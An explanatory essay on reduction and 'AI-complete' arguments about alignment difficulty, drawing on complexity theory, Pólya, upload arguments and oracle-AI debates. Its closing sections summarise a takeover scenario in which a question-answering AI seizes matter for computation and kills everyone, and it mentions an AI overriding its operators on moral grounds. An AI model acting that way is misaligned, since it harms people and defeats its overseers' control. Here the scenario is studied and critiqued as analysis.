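# Reduction and AI-completeness arguments about how hard AI alignment is

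## What a reduction is and what "AI-complete" means

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users want it to pursue or, on a more ambitious reading, goals that are good. Researchers disagree widely about how hard this is. Some people argue that aligning an AI is at least as hard as some other problem, such as settling the questions of ethics or understanding human language, and that since the other problem is very hard, alignment must be too.

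Reduction and AI-completeness arguments take their form, and often their vocabulary, from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. To show that a new problem is hard, a theorist usually shows that anyone who could solve it could also, with a little extra work, solve an old problem that people already believe to be hard. Computer scientists call this a reduction. AI researchers borrowed loosely from the same theory in the 1980s when they coined the term "AI-complete" for problems that seemed to need human-level intelligence.

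### A reduction on five dots

A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. For example, a graph might have five dots, numbered 1 to 5, with lines joining the pairs 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 3–5. Dots 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and dots 4 and 5 are each joined only to dot 3. Two questions about graphs are useful here.

The independent set problem is to decide, given a graph and a number k, whether the graph has k dots with no line between any two of them. If the dots are possible guests and the lines are quarrels, the problem is whether the host can invite k people, no two of whom have quarrelled. The vertex cover problem is to decide, given a graph and a number m, whether the graph has m dots such that every line has at least one of them at an end. In the guest example, the problem is whether the host can leave out m people so that every quarrel involves at least one of them.

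In the five-dot graph, dots 1, 4 and 5 form an independent set of size three. The other two dots, 2 and 3, form a vertex cover of size two, because each of the five lines touches at least one of them. In any graph, if no line joins two chosen dots, then every line has an end outside the chosen set, so the dots outside form a vertex cover. Conversely, if the dots outside touch every line, then no line joins two chosen dots. So a graph with n dots has an independent set of size k exactly when it has a vertex cover of size n − k.

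A machine that answers any vertex cover question can also be used to answer independent set questions, even if nobody knows how the machine works. To find out whether the five-dot graph has an independent set of size four, we ask the machine whether the graph has a vertex cover of size 5 − 4 = 1. The answer is no, because no single dot touches all five lines (dot 3 comes closest, missing only 1–2), so the graph has no independent set of size four. Translating the question takes one subtraction.

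Vertex cover is therefore at least as hard as independent set. If vertex cover had an easy solution, the subtraction would turn it into an easy solution of independent set, so any reason to think independent set is hard is also a reason to think vertex cover is hard. In general, a reduction turns any solution of problem A into a solution of problem B. It shows that A is at least as hard as B, apart from the work needed to translate one solution into the other. Textbooks say that B "reduces to" A, which confuses many people.

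The direction of a reduction matters. Independent set and vertex cover reduce to each other, since the same subtraction turns a machine for either problem into a machine for the other. Colouring is different. It is easy to find out whether the dots of a graph can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. If one dot is red, its neighbours must be blue, their neighbours must be red, and so on, until either the colouring works or two neighbours need the same colour. (If the graph is in separate pieces, each piece is checked this way.) With three colours, the choices aren't forced like this, and nobody knows a fast method that always works.

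A machine that solves the three-colour problem could also solve the two-colour problem. We add one dot to the graph, join it to all the others, and ask the machine whether three colours suffice for the enlarged graph. The new dot uses up one colour and leaves two for the rest. This reduction is valid, but it shows only that three-colouring is at least as hard as two-colouring, which is easy. To show that three-colouring is hard, we have to start from a problem already believed hard and show that a three-colouring machine would solve it.

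### Finding a solution and checking one

Complexity theorists measure how hard a problem is by how the time needed to solve it grows with the size n of the input. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that a method conventionally counts as efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in n, such as n², and as inefficient if the time grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. He compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He admits that the line is a little crude, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but would be useless. Still, it has matched practical experience well, and it suits reductions because an efficient procedure that calls on another efficient procedure is still efficient. An efficient translation combined with an efficient solver of A therefore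 gives an efficient solver of B.

P is the class of problems that some efficient method solves. NP is the class of problems for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution, whether or not anyone can find one efficiently. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial".) Independent set belongs to NP. To check a claim that certain dots in a 100-dot graph form an independent set, a computer has to look at 4,950 lines at most. Finding such a set by trying every possible selection of dots would mean trying about 10³⁰ selections, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion a second. Much cleverer methods can handle a 100-dot graph without great trouble, but every known method still takes exponential time on the worst graphs.

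The same gap exists between checking a mathematical proof and finding one. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson recounts, Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Checking a proof is routine because each line must follow from earlier ones by simple rules, but finding one by brute force means searching through about 2ⁿ strings. Gödel saw that if there were a fast method for deciding this problem, a machine could do the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms.

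P versus NP is the question of whether finding a solution to a problem in NP is ever really harder than checking one. Aaronson says that if P equalled NP, it would be as though anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a problem in logic is NP-complete. His proof covered every problem in NP, including those nobody had thought of yet. Later proofs were much easier because reductions chain together. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to show that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for one problem already known to be NP-hard. Richard Karp published a list of 21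 NP-complete problems in 1972, and thousands are now known, including scheduling, Sudoku, independent set, vertex cover and three-colouring.

NP-completeness is thus a conditional kind of hardness. As Aaronson puts it, none of these problems has an efficient solution unless P = NP. If someone found a fast method for vertex cover, every reduction on the list would remain correct, and all the problems would turn out to be easy. A reputation for difficulty also doesn't make a problem NP-complete. Much of the internet's cryptography relies on it being hard to split large numbers into their prime factors, yet Aaronson reports strong evidence that this problem is not NP-complete.

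This hardness is also worst-case hardness, meaning that no method solves every instance of the problem efficiently or, for some problems, at all. Typical instances may still be easy. Independent set is trivial on a graph with no lines, and programs now solve very large instances of many NP-complete problems that come up in industry. Cryptographers, by contrast, need problems that are hard in nearly every instance, because a code that is hard to break only in rare cases gives little protection.

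Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, an MIT survey of AI models of diplomacy, discusses a practical example of the difference between worst and typical cases. David Chapman had recently shown that planning for several goals at once is computationally intractable in full generality, yet people and governments do make plans. Mallery suggested that they seldom plan from first principles. Instead, they take an old plan that worked and ask how the present situation differs from the earlier one. This task is easier than the one in Chapman's theorem, and is presumably feasible because it doesn't guarantee success.

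### Any solver, at a stated price

It is easy to forget, when borrowing the theory for an informal argument, that a reduction works for any solver. The reduction from vertex cover to independent set assumed nothing about how the machine found its answers. The machine might use an unknown branch of mathematics or a very large table, and the subtraction would still work. Likewise, a claim that a problem has no efficient solution covers every possible algorithm, including those nobody has imagined, which is much of the reason such claims are so hard to prove.

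Aaronson notes that even if someone proved that natural selection would need exponential time to produce a certain ability, this would not prove that every algorithm does. Informal arguments about AI are very often limited in the same way, showing at best that the methods people currently have in mind would fail.

The other feature is how much work the translation takes, because a reduction proves nothing if the translator does all the work. Aaronson gives an example from complexity theory. Suppose a theorist wants to pick out the hardest problems in P, by analogy with NP-completeness, and calls a problem "P-complete" if an efficient translator with access to a solver for it could solve everything else in P. Then every problem in P qualifies, because efficient methods can by definition solve anything in P, so the translator doesn't need the solver. To make the definition meaningful, theorists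 use a much weaker translator, typically one with a tiny amount of working memory.

He applies the lesson to an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind, whether a waterfall could count as computing chess moves if its motions were interpreted in a suitable way. If the program that interprets the motions has to be able to play chess itself, the waterfall contributes nothing. Similarly, anyone who claims that a solution to alignment would solve some grand problem "with a little extra work" needs to say how much work, and compare it with the work of solving the grand problem directly.

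### Where "AI-complete" came from

Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, cites an encyclopedia entry to credit the term "AI-complete" to Fanya Montalvo, who is said to have proposed it in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". The earliest written use is slightly later, in Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming and computation. Mueller describes daydreaming as another AI-complete problem and explains that if we could solve any one problem of artificial intelligence, we could solve all the others. A year later, Mallery wrote in a footnote that natural language processing is AI-complete because a full solution to it requires a full solution to the problem of artificial intelligence. He doesn't say there who invented the term, but his acknowledgements list Montalvo among the people whose conversation had helped him.

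By 1991 the term had an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang that Eric Raymond edited. As Yampolskiy quotes it, the entry applies the term to problems whose solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", meaning the synthesis of a human-level intelligence, and calls such a problem "just too hard". Its examples are seeing, and understanding and speaking a language, as well as a human can. According to the entry, these problems might look self-contained, but every attempt to solve them so far had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need.

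Mueller's gloss and Raymond's make slightly different claims. Mueller's has the form of a reduction, in which a solution to an AI-complete problem can be used to solve the rest. Raymond's is that nobody will solve such a problem without first achieving human-level intelligence, and the evidence for it is a record of failures. That record is decent evidence about the methods people had tried by 1991, but much weaker evidence about methods they had not tried. It also gives no method for turning a system that sees well into one that can do everything else.

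The term "AI-complete" lacks most of the formal machinery of NP-completeness, starting with precise definitions of the problems. "Independent set" is an exact question with infinitely many instances of growing size, each with a right answer, but "seeing as well as a human" is not. A 1992 encyclopedia of AI, quoted by Yampolskiy, concluded that vision is AI-complete if interpreting images is understood "broadly enough", which suggests that it might not be under a narrower definition. Aaronson notes a related problem with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Complexity theory studies what happens as the input size n grows without limit, but human conversations have limits, so it is unclear whether extending the test to conversations of any length even makes sense.

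There is also no agreed class for such problems to be complete for. Anyone can show that a problem is in NP by giving a fast way to check proposed solutions. There is no comparable test for what counts as an AI problem, and people have proposed candidates including dreaming, foreign policy and the management of changes to biomedical databases. Finally, proved reductions are scarce. When researchers called a problem AI-complete in the 1980s and 1990s, they were mostly reporting a shared impression of how much background knowledge it seemed to require.

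Yampolskiy and others have since tried to define the term formally, but the informal use has persisted. The entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence, but notes that people mostly use the word to mean that something is qualitatively very difficult. That is fine as shorthand, but "alignment is AI-complete" is not backed by a proven reduction, as "vertex cover is NP-complete" is, so anyone who relies on the claim has to supply one. The comparison has also weakened over time, because building human-level AI seemed much harder in 1991 than it does today.

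### Two things people mean by alignment

"Alignment" has at least two meanings, and people conflate them when arguing about how hard alignment is. An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operators want. It has value alignment if it pursues what is actually good, or what people would endorse on reflection.

Suppose a landlord asks an AI system to get as many long-standing tenants as possible out of a building by spring, using only lawful means. An intent-aligned system would try to do this using methods the landlord would approve of. A value-aligned system might well refuse, or try to talk the landlord out of it. A system that overrode its operators whenever it thought they were morally mistaken would not be intent-aligned, even if its judgement was good. An intent-aligned system can also be incompetent, because it only has to try to do what the landlord wants.

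People often argue that an aligned AI must know what is right in the situations it meets, that philosophers have not worked out what is right, and that alignment is therefore at least as hard as ethics. The first premise is at least plausible for value alignment, but it looks false as stated for intent alignment, because an intent-aligned system needs to know what its operators want, which is a question about particular people. Someone who accepts the premise for value alignment therefore can't use the argument to show that getting a model to follow its users' wishes is at least as hard as ethics.

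The slide can also be comforting, as when someone observes that chatbots mostly do what their users ask and concludes that a far more powerful system, acting on its own judgement, would do good. The two senses overlap somewhat, since people want many things they never mention, some of them moral. But a claim about how hard alignment is means little until its author has picked one sense.

In one sense or the other, people have compared alignment with these problems:

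- Building a safe question-answering AI, a system that acts only by answering questions. (Its other name is "oracle AI", which has nothing to do with the oracles of complexity theory, the imaginary solvers that appear in reductions.) Some people argue that even this modest-looking project is "Friendly AI-complete", a phrase from 2008 for a problem whose solution would amount to building an AI with good goals.
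- Solving ethics, or at any rate enough of it to tell a machine what to aim at.
- Understanding human language, with all the context and common sense that this involves, on the grounds that an AI cannot carry out a wish it has misunderstood.
- Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK: getting a model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer.
- Behaving well on every input that an adversary could devise, and the related problem of deciding, for any program whatever, how it will behave, which theorems going back to the 1930s show that no method can do.
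- Doing alignment research. If this takes general intelligence, then people who hope to hand the work to an AI will need a generally intelligent one, and some reason to trust it before the work is finished.

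## How to write out and test a claim that alignment is at least as hard as something else

It is easier to judge one of these comparisons after writing it out in full, because informal versions tend to leave out the steps that cause trouble. Let A be alignment, in whichever sense the arguer has picked, and let B be the other problem. A complete argument makes three claims:

1. Anyone with a solution of A, whatever it looks like, could turn it into a solution of B at a translation cost of at most t.
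2. Nobody could solve B for less than some large amount, by any available means.
3. The translation cost is much smaller than that amount.

Someone who says that alignment must be very hard because it would involve solving ethics has stated a version of claim 1, assumed claim 2 and left out claim 3.

### An inequality for costs

Write c(X) for the least cost of solving a problem X by any available means. The unit could be money or researcher-years (one researcher working for one year), as long as it stays the same throughout. One way to solve B is to solve A as cheaply as possible and then translate, which costs c(A) + t. There may be a cheaper way, but the cheapest way can't cost more than this one, so

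c(B) ≤ c(A) + t.

Subtracting t from both sides gives

c(A) ≥ c(B) − t.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving B takes at least 1,000 researcher-years and that translating a solution of A into a solution of B takes 10. Then solving A takes at least 990. If somebody solved A in 300, they could solve B in 310, contradicting the assumption. If the translation takes 400, the lower bound on A drops to 600. If it takes 1,200, the bound is −200, which is no constraint because effort can't be negative. The inequality never gives an upper bound on A, which might take a million researcher-years.

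A translation can take a lot of work without spoiling the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) discuss turning a mathematician's ordinary proof into a formal one that a computer can check step by step. This can take skilled people a long time, but Dean and Naibo think finding the ordinary proof is typically much harder. If they are right, a theorem whose formal proof is very hard to obtain must also have an ordinary proof that is very hard to find, because formalising accounts for only a small part of the difficulty.

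Claim 1 has to cover every solution of A, because the translation effort has to apply to whichever solution turns out to be easiest. Suppose that one approach to A takes 990 units of work and yields B with almost no extra work, while another takes 50 and yields nothing useful for B. Then A takes 50 units of work, however much B takes.

### An inequality for dates

People who argue about AI often care less about cost than about whether something will happen in time. Pick a date, say the end of 2040. If researchers solve A by then and also finish the translation by then, they have solved B by then. So the probability of B by the date is at least the probability of A by the date, multiplied by the probability that the translation comes in time, given A. Rearranging gives

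P(A by the date) ≤ P(B by the date) / P(translation in time, given A).

Suppose a forecaster gives B a 12% chance by the end of 2040 and thinks that, if researchers solve A by then, there is an 80% chance they will also have translated the solution to B by then. She can give A a chance of at most 0.12/0.8, or 15%. If she lowers the translation probability to 30%, her limit for A rises to 40%. At 10%, the limit would be 120%, so the argument doesn't constrain her estimate for A. She can easily set the translation probability too high, because a solution to A in December 2040 would leave almost no time to translate it. One remedy is to give B a later deadline, for example by comparing A by 2040 with B by 2045.

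The inequality can also be used to check whether someone's forecasts are consistent. A forecaster who gives alignment a 50% chance by 2040, and the translation 80%, must give B at least 40%. If she had given B 12%, she would have to change at least one of the three numbers, but the inequality doesn't determine which. She could lower her forecast for alignment or just as well raise her forecast for B.

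### The equivocation about methods

Many arguments of this type assume without saying so that the forecast for alignment is the one that must be revised. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that B would take 1,000 researcher-years if people tackled it directly, that A would take 200 and that the translation would take 10. Someone who knows the 1,000 and the 10, but not the 200, subtracts 10 from 1,000 and wrongly concludes that A must take at least 990.

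This is wrong by a factor of five, although the inequality is sound. Solving A first gives B for 210, so the least cost of B is at most 210, and 1,000 is only the cost of the direct route. If no route is cheaper than the one through A, the inequality gives a floor of 210 − 10 = 200 for A, but we already had to know A's cost to calculate it.

The mistake is to treat "hard by the methods we have in mind" as if it meant "hard by every method". A known method for solving B puts an upper bound on c(B), but the argument needs a lower bound. Aaronson uses factoring to show how far apart the two can be. Trying every possible divisor of an n-digit number takes roughly 2ⁿ steps, while for the fastest known method the exponent is roughly the cube root of n. Someone who knew only the slow method would have badly overestimated how hard factoring is, and we may be overestimating it too, since nobody has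 proved that no faster method exists.

Studying the direct route more closely won't fix the mistake. To use 1,000 as the least effort B can take, the arguer has to know that no route to B takes less, including the route through A. She would therefore already have to know that A and the translation together take at least 1,000, which is what she set out to prove.

Someone who argues that alignment (A) is hard because solving it would solve a hard problem (B) needs evidence that B is hard to solve even by way of A. Complexity theorists have some evidence of this kind for NP-complete problems, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for all, so every failed search for one was in effect a failed search for all of them. A record of failure at B is evidence that A is hard to the extent that the people who failed could have tried to solve B through A, and would have done so if A were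 easy.

### Two readings of one reduction

Showing that A is at least as hard as B doesn't show that A is hard, because B may be easy. George Pólya's *How to Solve It* gives the equation x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0. If we write y for x², it becomes y² − 13y + 36 = 0, which is quadratic and has the solutions 4 and 9, so x is 2, −2, 3 or −3. Anyone who can solve the quadratic can therefore solve the original equation by also taking two square roots. Apart from that extra work, the quadratic is at least as hard as the original. We already know that quadratics are easy, so we conclude that the original equation is easy too, not that quadratics are hard.

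A reduction by itself rules out only the case where A is easy and B is hard. How it should change someone's probabilities depends on what they were before. Suppose someone gives A a 40% chance of being easy and B a 20% chance, and treats the two as independent. She then gives 8% to both being easy, 32% to A being easy and B hard, 12% to A being hard and B easy, and 48% to both being hard. If she learns of a reduction that turns any solution of A into a solution of B with little work, she drops the 32% case and rescales the rest. Her probability that A is easy falls from 40% to about 12%, and her probability that B is easy rises from 20% to about 29%.

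A second person starts out 90% confident that A is easy and, like the first, 20% confident that B is easy. The same calculation lowers her confidence that A is easy to about 64% and raises her confidence that B is easy to about 71%. Both people reasoned correctly from the same fact, but it gives the first mainly a reason to think A is hard and the second mainly a reason to think B is easier than it looked. Anyone who uses a reduction to argue that A is hard should therefore explain why we should be more confident that B is hard than that A is easy.

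### Uploading a human mind

An upload, or emulation, is a computer program that runs a copy of a particular person's mind, in the simplest version made from a detailed scan of the brain. The LessWrong essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* begins with the observation that a faster copy of a person could be more capable than the original and still share her aims. This would be near-perfect alignment between a weaker mind and a stronger one, and the essay's hypothesis is that it is essentially the only such case.

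The essayist makes two claims whose implications run in opposite directions. "Upload sufficiency" is the claim that a person's upload would be aligned with that person, or at least would care about her a little. "Upload necessity" is the claim that an AI aligned with a person has to contain an emulation of her. In the weak version, alignment is very difficult in practice with any other design, and in the strong version, no other design can achieve perfect alignment.

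If an aligned AI must contain an emulation of a person, then emulation reduces to alignment, because anyone who has an aligned AI also has the emulation inside it. The essayist gives the example of an AI that learns what a person wants by watching her and uses its model of her in every decision. To predict her preferences across very varied tasks, the model may have to improve until it is a full emulation.

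An aligned AI could also lead to an upload more directly. If it is capable enough, its owner can ask it to invent a brain scanner and upload them. In a reply to a reader, the essayist allows that a powerful outside AI might serve the essayist's values well if it uploaded the essayist immediately.

A pessimist might build on this direct route by arguing that neuroscientists may need many decades to learn how to upload a human brain, and that an aligned AI could do it for us. The pessimist concludes that alignment is at least as hard as uploading and will also take many decades.

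The estimate of many decades, however, is for neuroscientists without an aligned superhuman AI, and their slow progress is very little evidence about how long uploading would take with one. If the AI isn't clever enough to speed things up much, then using it to achieve uploading takes nearly as much work as uploading does now, and the argument still gives no lower bound on how hard alignment is.

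The essayist, by contrast, sees the link between the two problems as a way to get an upload. Someone who can't scan her brain can run a program that gradually learns about her and acts on its best guess about her interests, until it amounts to an emulation. The essayist proposes training such a program from scratch to imitate one person, using her actions and recordings from her brain. Uploading by learning could then come before uploading by scanning, although the essayist admits that much about how such programs generalise is still unsolved.

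Upload necessity improves on the pessimist's argument in one respect, because if every aligned AI contains an emulation, the translation takes little work however capable the AI is. But the evidence for upload necessity is thin. The essayist reports never having seen another convincing plan for alignment, though many smart people have looked for one. That gives little reason to rule out plans nobody has thought of yet. The essayist would like to see a theorem showing that an aligned agent must contain a model of the person it serves, but knows of no airtight argument on either side. Even such a theorem would not show that the agent must contain an emulation, since a model can leave out a great deal. The essayist says, for example, that the AI need not know how the person bends her wrist when flossing.

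### The inventor's paradox

Pólya describes the situation in claim 1 almost exactly, and with the same letters. Two problems, A and B, are both unsolved. Solving A would fully solve B, but solving B would give at most some information about A. He calls A the more ambitious problem. He recommends, with some cautions about wasted effort, that people stuck on B consider working on A, because "the more ambitious plan may have more chances of success". He calls this the inventor's paradox.

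One of his examples starts from the fact that 1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100. The sum of the first four cubes is a square, as are the sums of the first two, three and five. A natural guess is that the sum of the first n cubes is always a square, but this is awkward to prove one step at a time, because knowing only that the sum so far is a square doesn't tell us that adding the next cube will give another. Adding the fifth cube, 125, to 100 gives 225, which is 15², but adding it to a different square, 64, would give 189, which is not a square.

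A stronger claim is that the sum of the first n cubes is the square of 1 + 2 + … + n, which specifies the square for each n. A few lines of algebra show that going from one of these squares to the next adds exactly the next cube, which completes the proof. The stronger claim immediately implies the weaker one, that the sum is always a square, yet it is much easier to prove.

Alexander Bogomolny collected dozens of related examples in *Inventor's Paradox*, a page on his mathematics website Cut the Knot. One asks for a plane that passes through a given point outside an octahedron and cuts the octahedron's volume in half. It is easier to solve this for every solid with a centre of symmetry than to calculate with the octahedron's eight faces, because the centre is then the only feature to work with. Any plane through the centre halves such a solid, so we take one that also passes through the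 given point.

These examples are consistent with the inequality, even though A immediately yields B and seems easier than B, because the inequality compares the least effort each one requires. A proof of the stronger statement about cubes also proves the weaker one, so the weaker one can't require more effort. It seemed harder because people considered only the direct route. The same reasoning applies to probabilities. If a direct attack on B has a 10% chance of success and the plan that goes through A has a 50% chance, then B has at least a 50% chance of being achieved. Pólya's ambitious plan is more likely to succeed than the modest plan, but A is no more likely to be achieved than B.

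Pólya does draw attention to the effort of thinking of A in the first place, which c(A) leaves out. In such cases, he says, the main achievement in solving the special problem is inventing the general one, and only a minor part of the work remains after that. This doesn't affect comparisons with alignment, because anyone who offers such a comparison has already named both problems.

The paradox also doesn't show that alignment is easy. Pólya recommends the more ambitious plan only if it comes from some vision of what lies beyond the immediate problem, not from mere pretension. In the examples, the general problem is easier because it removes distracting detail or gives the solver a more exact claim to test. Anyone who hopes that alignment will be an easy route to solving some other hard problem has to explain what would make it easier in one of these ways.

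### Six checks

The three claims can fail in several ways, and a reader can often spot the failure in the argument's wording. The checks below go roughly from those that need only a careful reading to those that need outside evidence.

To show that alignment is at least as hard as B, an argument has to go from a solution of alignment to a solution of B. An argument from B to alignment gives only an upper bound. If solving B takes 1,000 units of work and turning B into alignment takes 10, then alignment takes at most 1,010, and it might take 5. Phrases such as "if we could do B, we would have aligned AI", "B would be enough" and "alignment is just B" signal an argument from B to alignment. Upload sufficiency is a claim of this kind. It is disputed, and another LessWrong writer points out in *3. Uploading* that humans are not aligned with one another, so uploads of them would not be either.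 Settling that dispute would not show that alignment is at least as hard as uploading. "Alignment requires B" does support a claim that alignment is at least as hard as B if it means that every solution of alignment would include a solution of B, but people also use "requires" for something that would merely be a sensible first step.

The next step is to check what counts as a solution. A word such as "truly", "fully" or "perfectly" in one premise, but not in the conclusion, is a sign that the standard has changed. Strong upload necessity is about perfect alignment. If true, it sets a minimum difficulty for perfect alignment only, and an AI that is safe and useful without being perfectly aligned might be far easier to build. The standard for B can change too. Friends seem to be a counterexample to upload necessity, since they care about each other without running copies of each other's minds.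 The essayist answers that the closeness of a friendship essentially is the detail with which the friends simulate each other. But if a friend's picture of you counts as an emulation, then emulations are easy to make, and the difficulty of scanning a brain is irrelevant. Pólya warns of the same danger in chains of reductions, where a solver who moves to a narrower condition and then to a wider one can lose the original problem. This check is especially important for arguments that alignment requires solving ethics.

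The argument depends on how hard B is now, and B can get easier as new methods appear. Phrases such as "notoriously difficult" and "decades of failure" should prompt the reader to ask when the writer, or the writer's source, last checked. Suppose the least effort needed to solve B has since fallen from 1,000 units to 30, and turning a solution to alignment into a solution to B still takes 10. The lower bound on the effort alignment needs has then fallen from 990 to 20. Once somebody has solved B, the argument no longer gives a lower bound. Alignment could still be hard, because the argument never implied that it was no harder than B. Understanding human language is the clearest example of a B that has become easier.

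The fourth check is whether the argument covers every solution or only the known methods. The equivocation about methods can affect claim 2, as with the 1,000 researcher-years, but also claim 1, when every approach to alignment that the arguer knows of involves solving B. Typical signs are "the AI would have to", "the only way to do this" and "how else could it work?" One test is to imagine an aligned AI in a sealed box that nobody can open or explain, and to ask whether its owner could still get a solution to B from it. If the argument relies on what the designers must have understood to build the box, it covers only designers who work in the expected way. Arguments about getting an AI to report what it knows often depend on this distinction.

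Some arguments move from the worst case to the typical one. The signs are words like "in general", "arbitrary" or "guarantee" in a premise, followed by a conclusion about the systems people will actually build. Aaronson shows how much the difficulty of a question depends on the family of questions one has in mind. People find it very hard to tell whether a large number is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers). But they can tell at once that 432,150 is composite if they notice that it ends in 0, since all such large numbers are composite.

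Dean and Naibo's main argument is a good one to practise on because they write out all their premises. They start from theorems showing that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof from the standard axioms. They take this to mean that deciding arbitrary instances is inherently difficult for any computer that people can build and use. They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions in mathematics. The premise is about arbitrary statements, but the conclusion is about the questions mathematicians choose to work on, so the theorems would still hold if a machine settled every famous conjecture. Dean and Naibo see this gap and treat it as important. They compare it with testing whether a number is prime, where numbers of the form 2ᵐ − 1 have a special test that is easier than the general ones. Open questions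 in mathematics might likewise be easier than statements in general, or harder.

The last thing to check is who does the solving, because any estimate of the work a problem takes assumes some workforce. An argument can easily leave the workforce out, as in "uploading is fifty years away", or use "we" to mean human researchers in one premise and humans with powerful AI in the next. If AI systems could do nine tenths of the work on B, the human work would fall from 1,000 researcher-years to 100, and with 10 researcher-years for the translation, the lower bound on the human work alignment takes would fall to 90. The pessimist's argument from uploading fails this check because it estimates the work on B for a human workforce and then has a machine solve B. Optimists can make a similar mistake by counting a trustworthy, highly capable AI among the means available for solving alignment, which assumes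 that a good part of alignment has already been solved.

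## Which way the argument runs: AI that only answers questions

People who worry about powerful AI have often suggested avoiding the alignment problem by building an AI that only answers questions. Such a machine seems far less dangerous than one that acts on the world, because it can't spend money or build anything, and its owners can ignore an answer they don't like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, argued in a 2008 essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that these plans run into the same problem in a less obvious place. He called such a machine "FAI-complete", short for "Friendly AI-complete", where "Friendly AI" means an AI with good goals. Others have since said the same of several more designs.

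Yudkowsky argues that a solution to question-answering could be used to solve alignment, so his argument can show only that question-answering is at least as hard as alignment, not that alignment is hard.

### A question whose answer is an aligned AI

Suppose a machine correctly answers any question its owner types in English. She could ask, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" The correct answer is a program, and running it gives her an AI with value alignment. If she prefers intent alignment, she can ask for the code of an AI that always tries to do what she wants. Either way, building the question-answering machine also solves alignment, except for the steps of typing a question and running a program.

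Let A be alignment, as before, and let B be building a machine that answers every question correctly. The inequality for costs then holds with A and B in each other's places:

c(B) ≥ c(A) − t.

This argument gives a lower bound on how hard it is to build the question-answering AI, but not on how hard alignment is. It is equally sound whether alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years or 50, so it gives no reason to prefer either figure.

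This direction suited Yudkowsky's purpose because he was writing for people who already found alignment intimidating and thought they had found a way around it. His general complaint was that clever proposals of this sort tend to hide the original problem in their second step. But the reduction gives people who think alignment is easy no reason to change their minds, since they can accept it and conclude that a perfect question-answering machine may be easy too.

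The word "complete" implies that the two problems are equivalent, but proving that takes a reduction in each direction, and the argument gives only one. The other looks easy to supply, since anyone who has an aligned and sufficiently capable AI can ask it questions, although it might refuse dangerous ones, such as how to make a plague. That would make alignment at least about as hard as building the question-answering machine. But this only shows that alignment is hard if we have a reason to think the machine is hard to build that doesn't depend on alignment being hard. If the only reason is that the machine's answers would include how to build an aligned AI, the argument is circular.

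### Whether answering takes goals

*Dreams of Friendliness* also argues that a question-answering AI would be hard to make safe whatever its owner asked it. Yudkowsky disputes the claim, often made by people who propose such an AI, that it wouldn't need any goals. He argues that the machine has to pick out a good answer from a vast number of possibilities, decide what to find out, and, in the designs he had in mind, improve its own code. All this takes powerful optimisation, whether or not we use the word "goal". He compares it to telling someone the time. Saying "7:30" doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but it depends on wanting to answer, having bought a watch, and having learned as a baby to turn one's head.

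The wiki article *Oracle AI* goes further, arguing that a machine that selects for correct beliefs could do better with more computing power, so it might turn all the matter outside its box into computers, killing everyone. The weak point is the step from choosing among answers to acting on the world to get better ones. A chess program chooses among an enormous number of lines of play but never tries to acquire more processors, because it searches only over chess moves. A much more capable machine might search more widely, but that depends on how its developers build and train it and doesn't follow from its selecting answers.

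A designer might try to rule out the danger by giving the AI the goal of affecting the world only through its answers, with an infinite penalty for breaking the rule. Yudkowsky explains that this fails because even a spinning hard drive's gravity moves nearby objects, by perhaps the width of a neutron, and such tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. Every option, including doing nothing, therefore incurs the infinite penalty, so the rule gives the AI no basis for choosing. A better rule would have to specify which effects count and allow the kind of answers the programmers meant, and Yudkowsky regards writing it as a substantial piece of Friendly AI work.

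He clarifies that he is arguing that question-answering and alignment share some difficult parts, not that nobody could build such a system. This is plausible but weaker than a reduction, because two problems can share a difficult part while one has many other parts that the other lacks.

### Advisers, predictors and nannies

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, extended the argument to a family of designs in *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser 2012). He separated systems that have goals but may only answer questions from systems that are supposed to have no goals. He divided the second group into Advisors, which say what we ought to do; Question-Answerers, which take questions of any kind; and Predictors, which forecast future data. He argued that many of these proposals are either unsafe or Friendly AI-complete.

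For Question-Answerers, the argument is a dilemma. If the system can correctly tell us what we ought to do, it has solved the problem of good goals. If it can't, many of its other answers will be unsafe, because it may recommend a course of action without understanding what people would object to in it.

The first half of the argument repeats Yudkowsky's reduction. The second half depends on a high standard of safety. A chemistry textbook contains no guidance on what we ought to do, and a reckless reader could hurt someone with it, but few people would call it unsafe in the sense that matters here. Doctors can test a drug suggested by a machine as they would test one suggested by a human chemist. The argument is stronger for plans so complicated that no test would reveal the harm in time.

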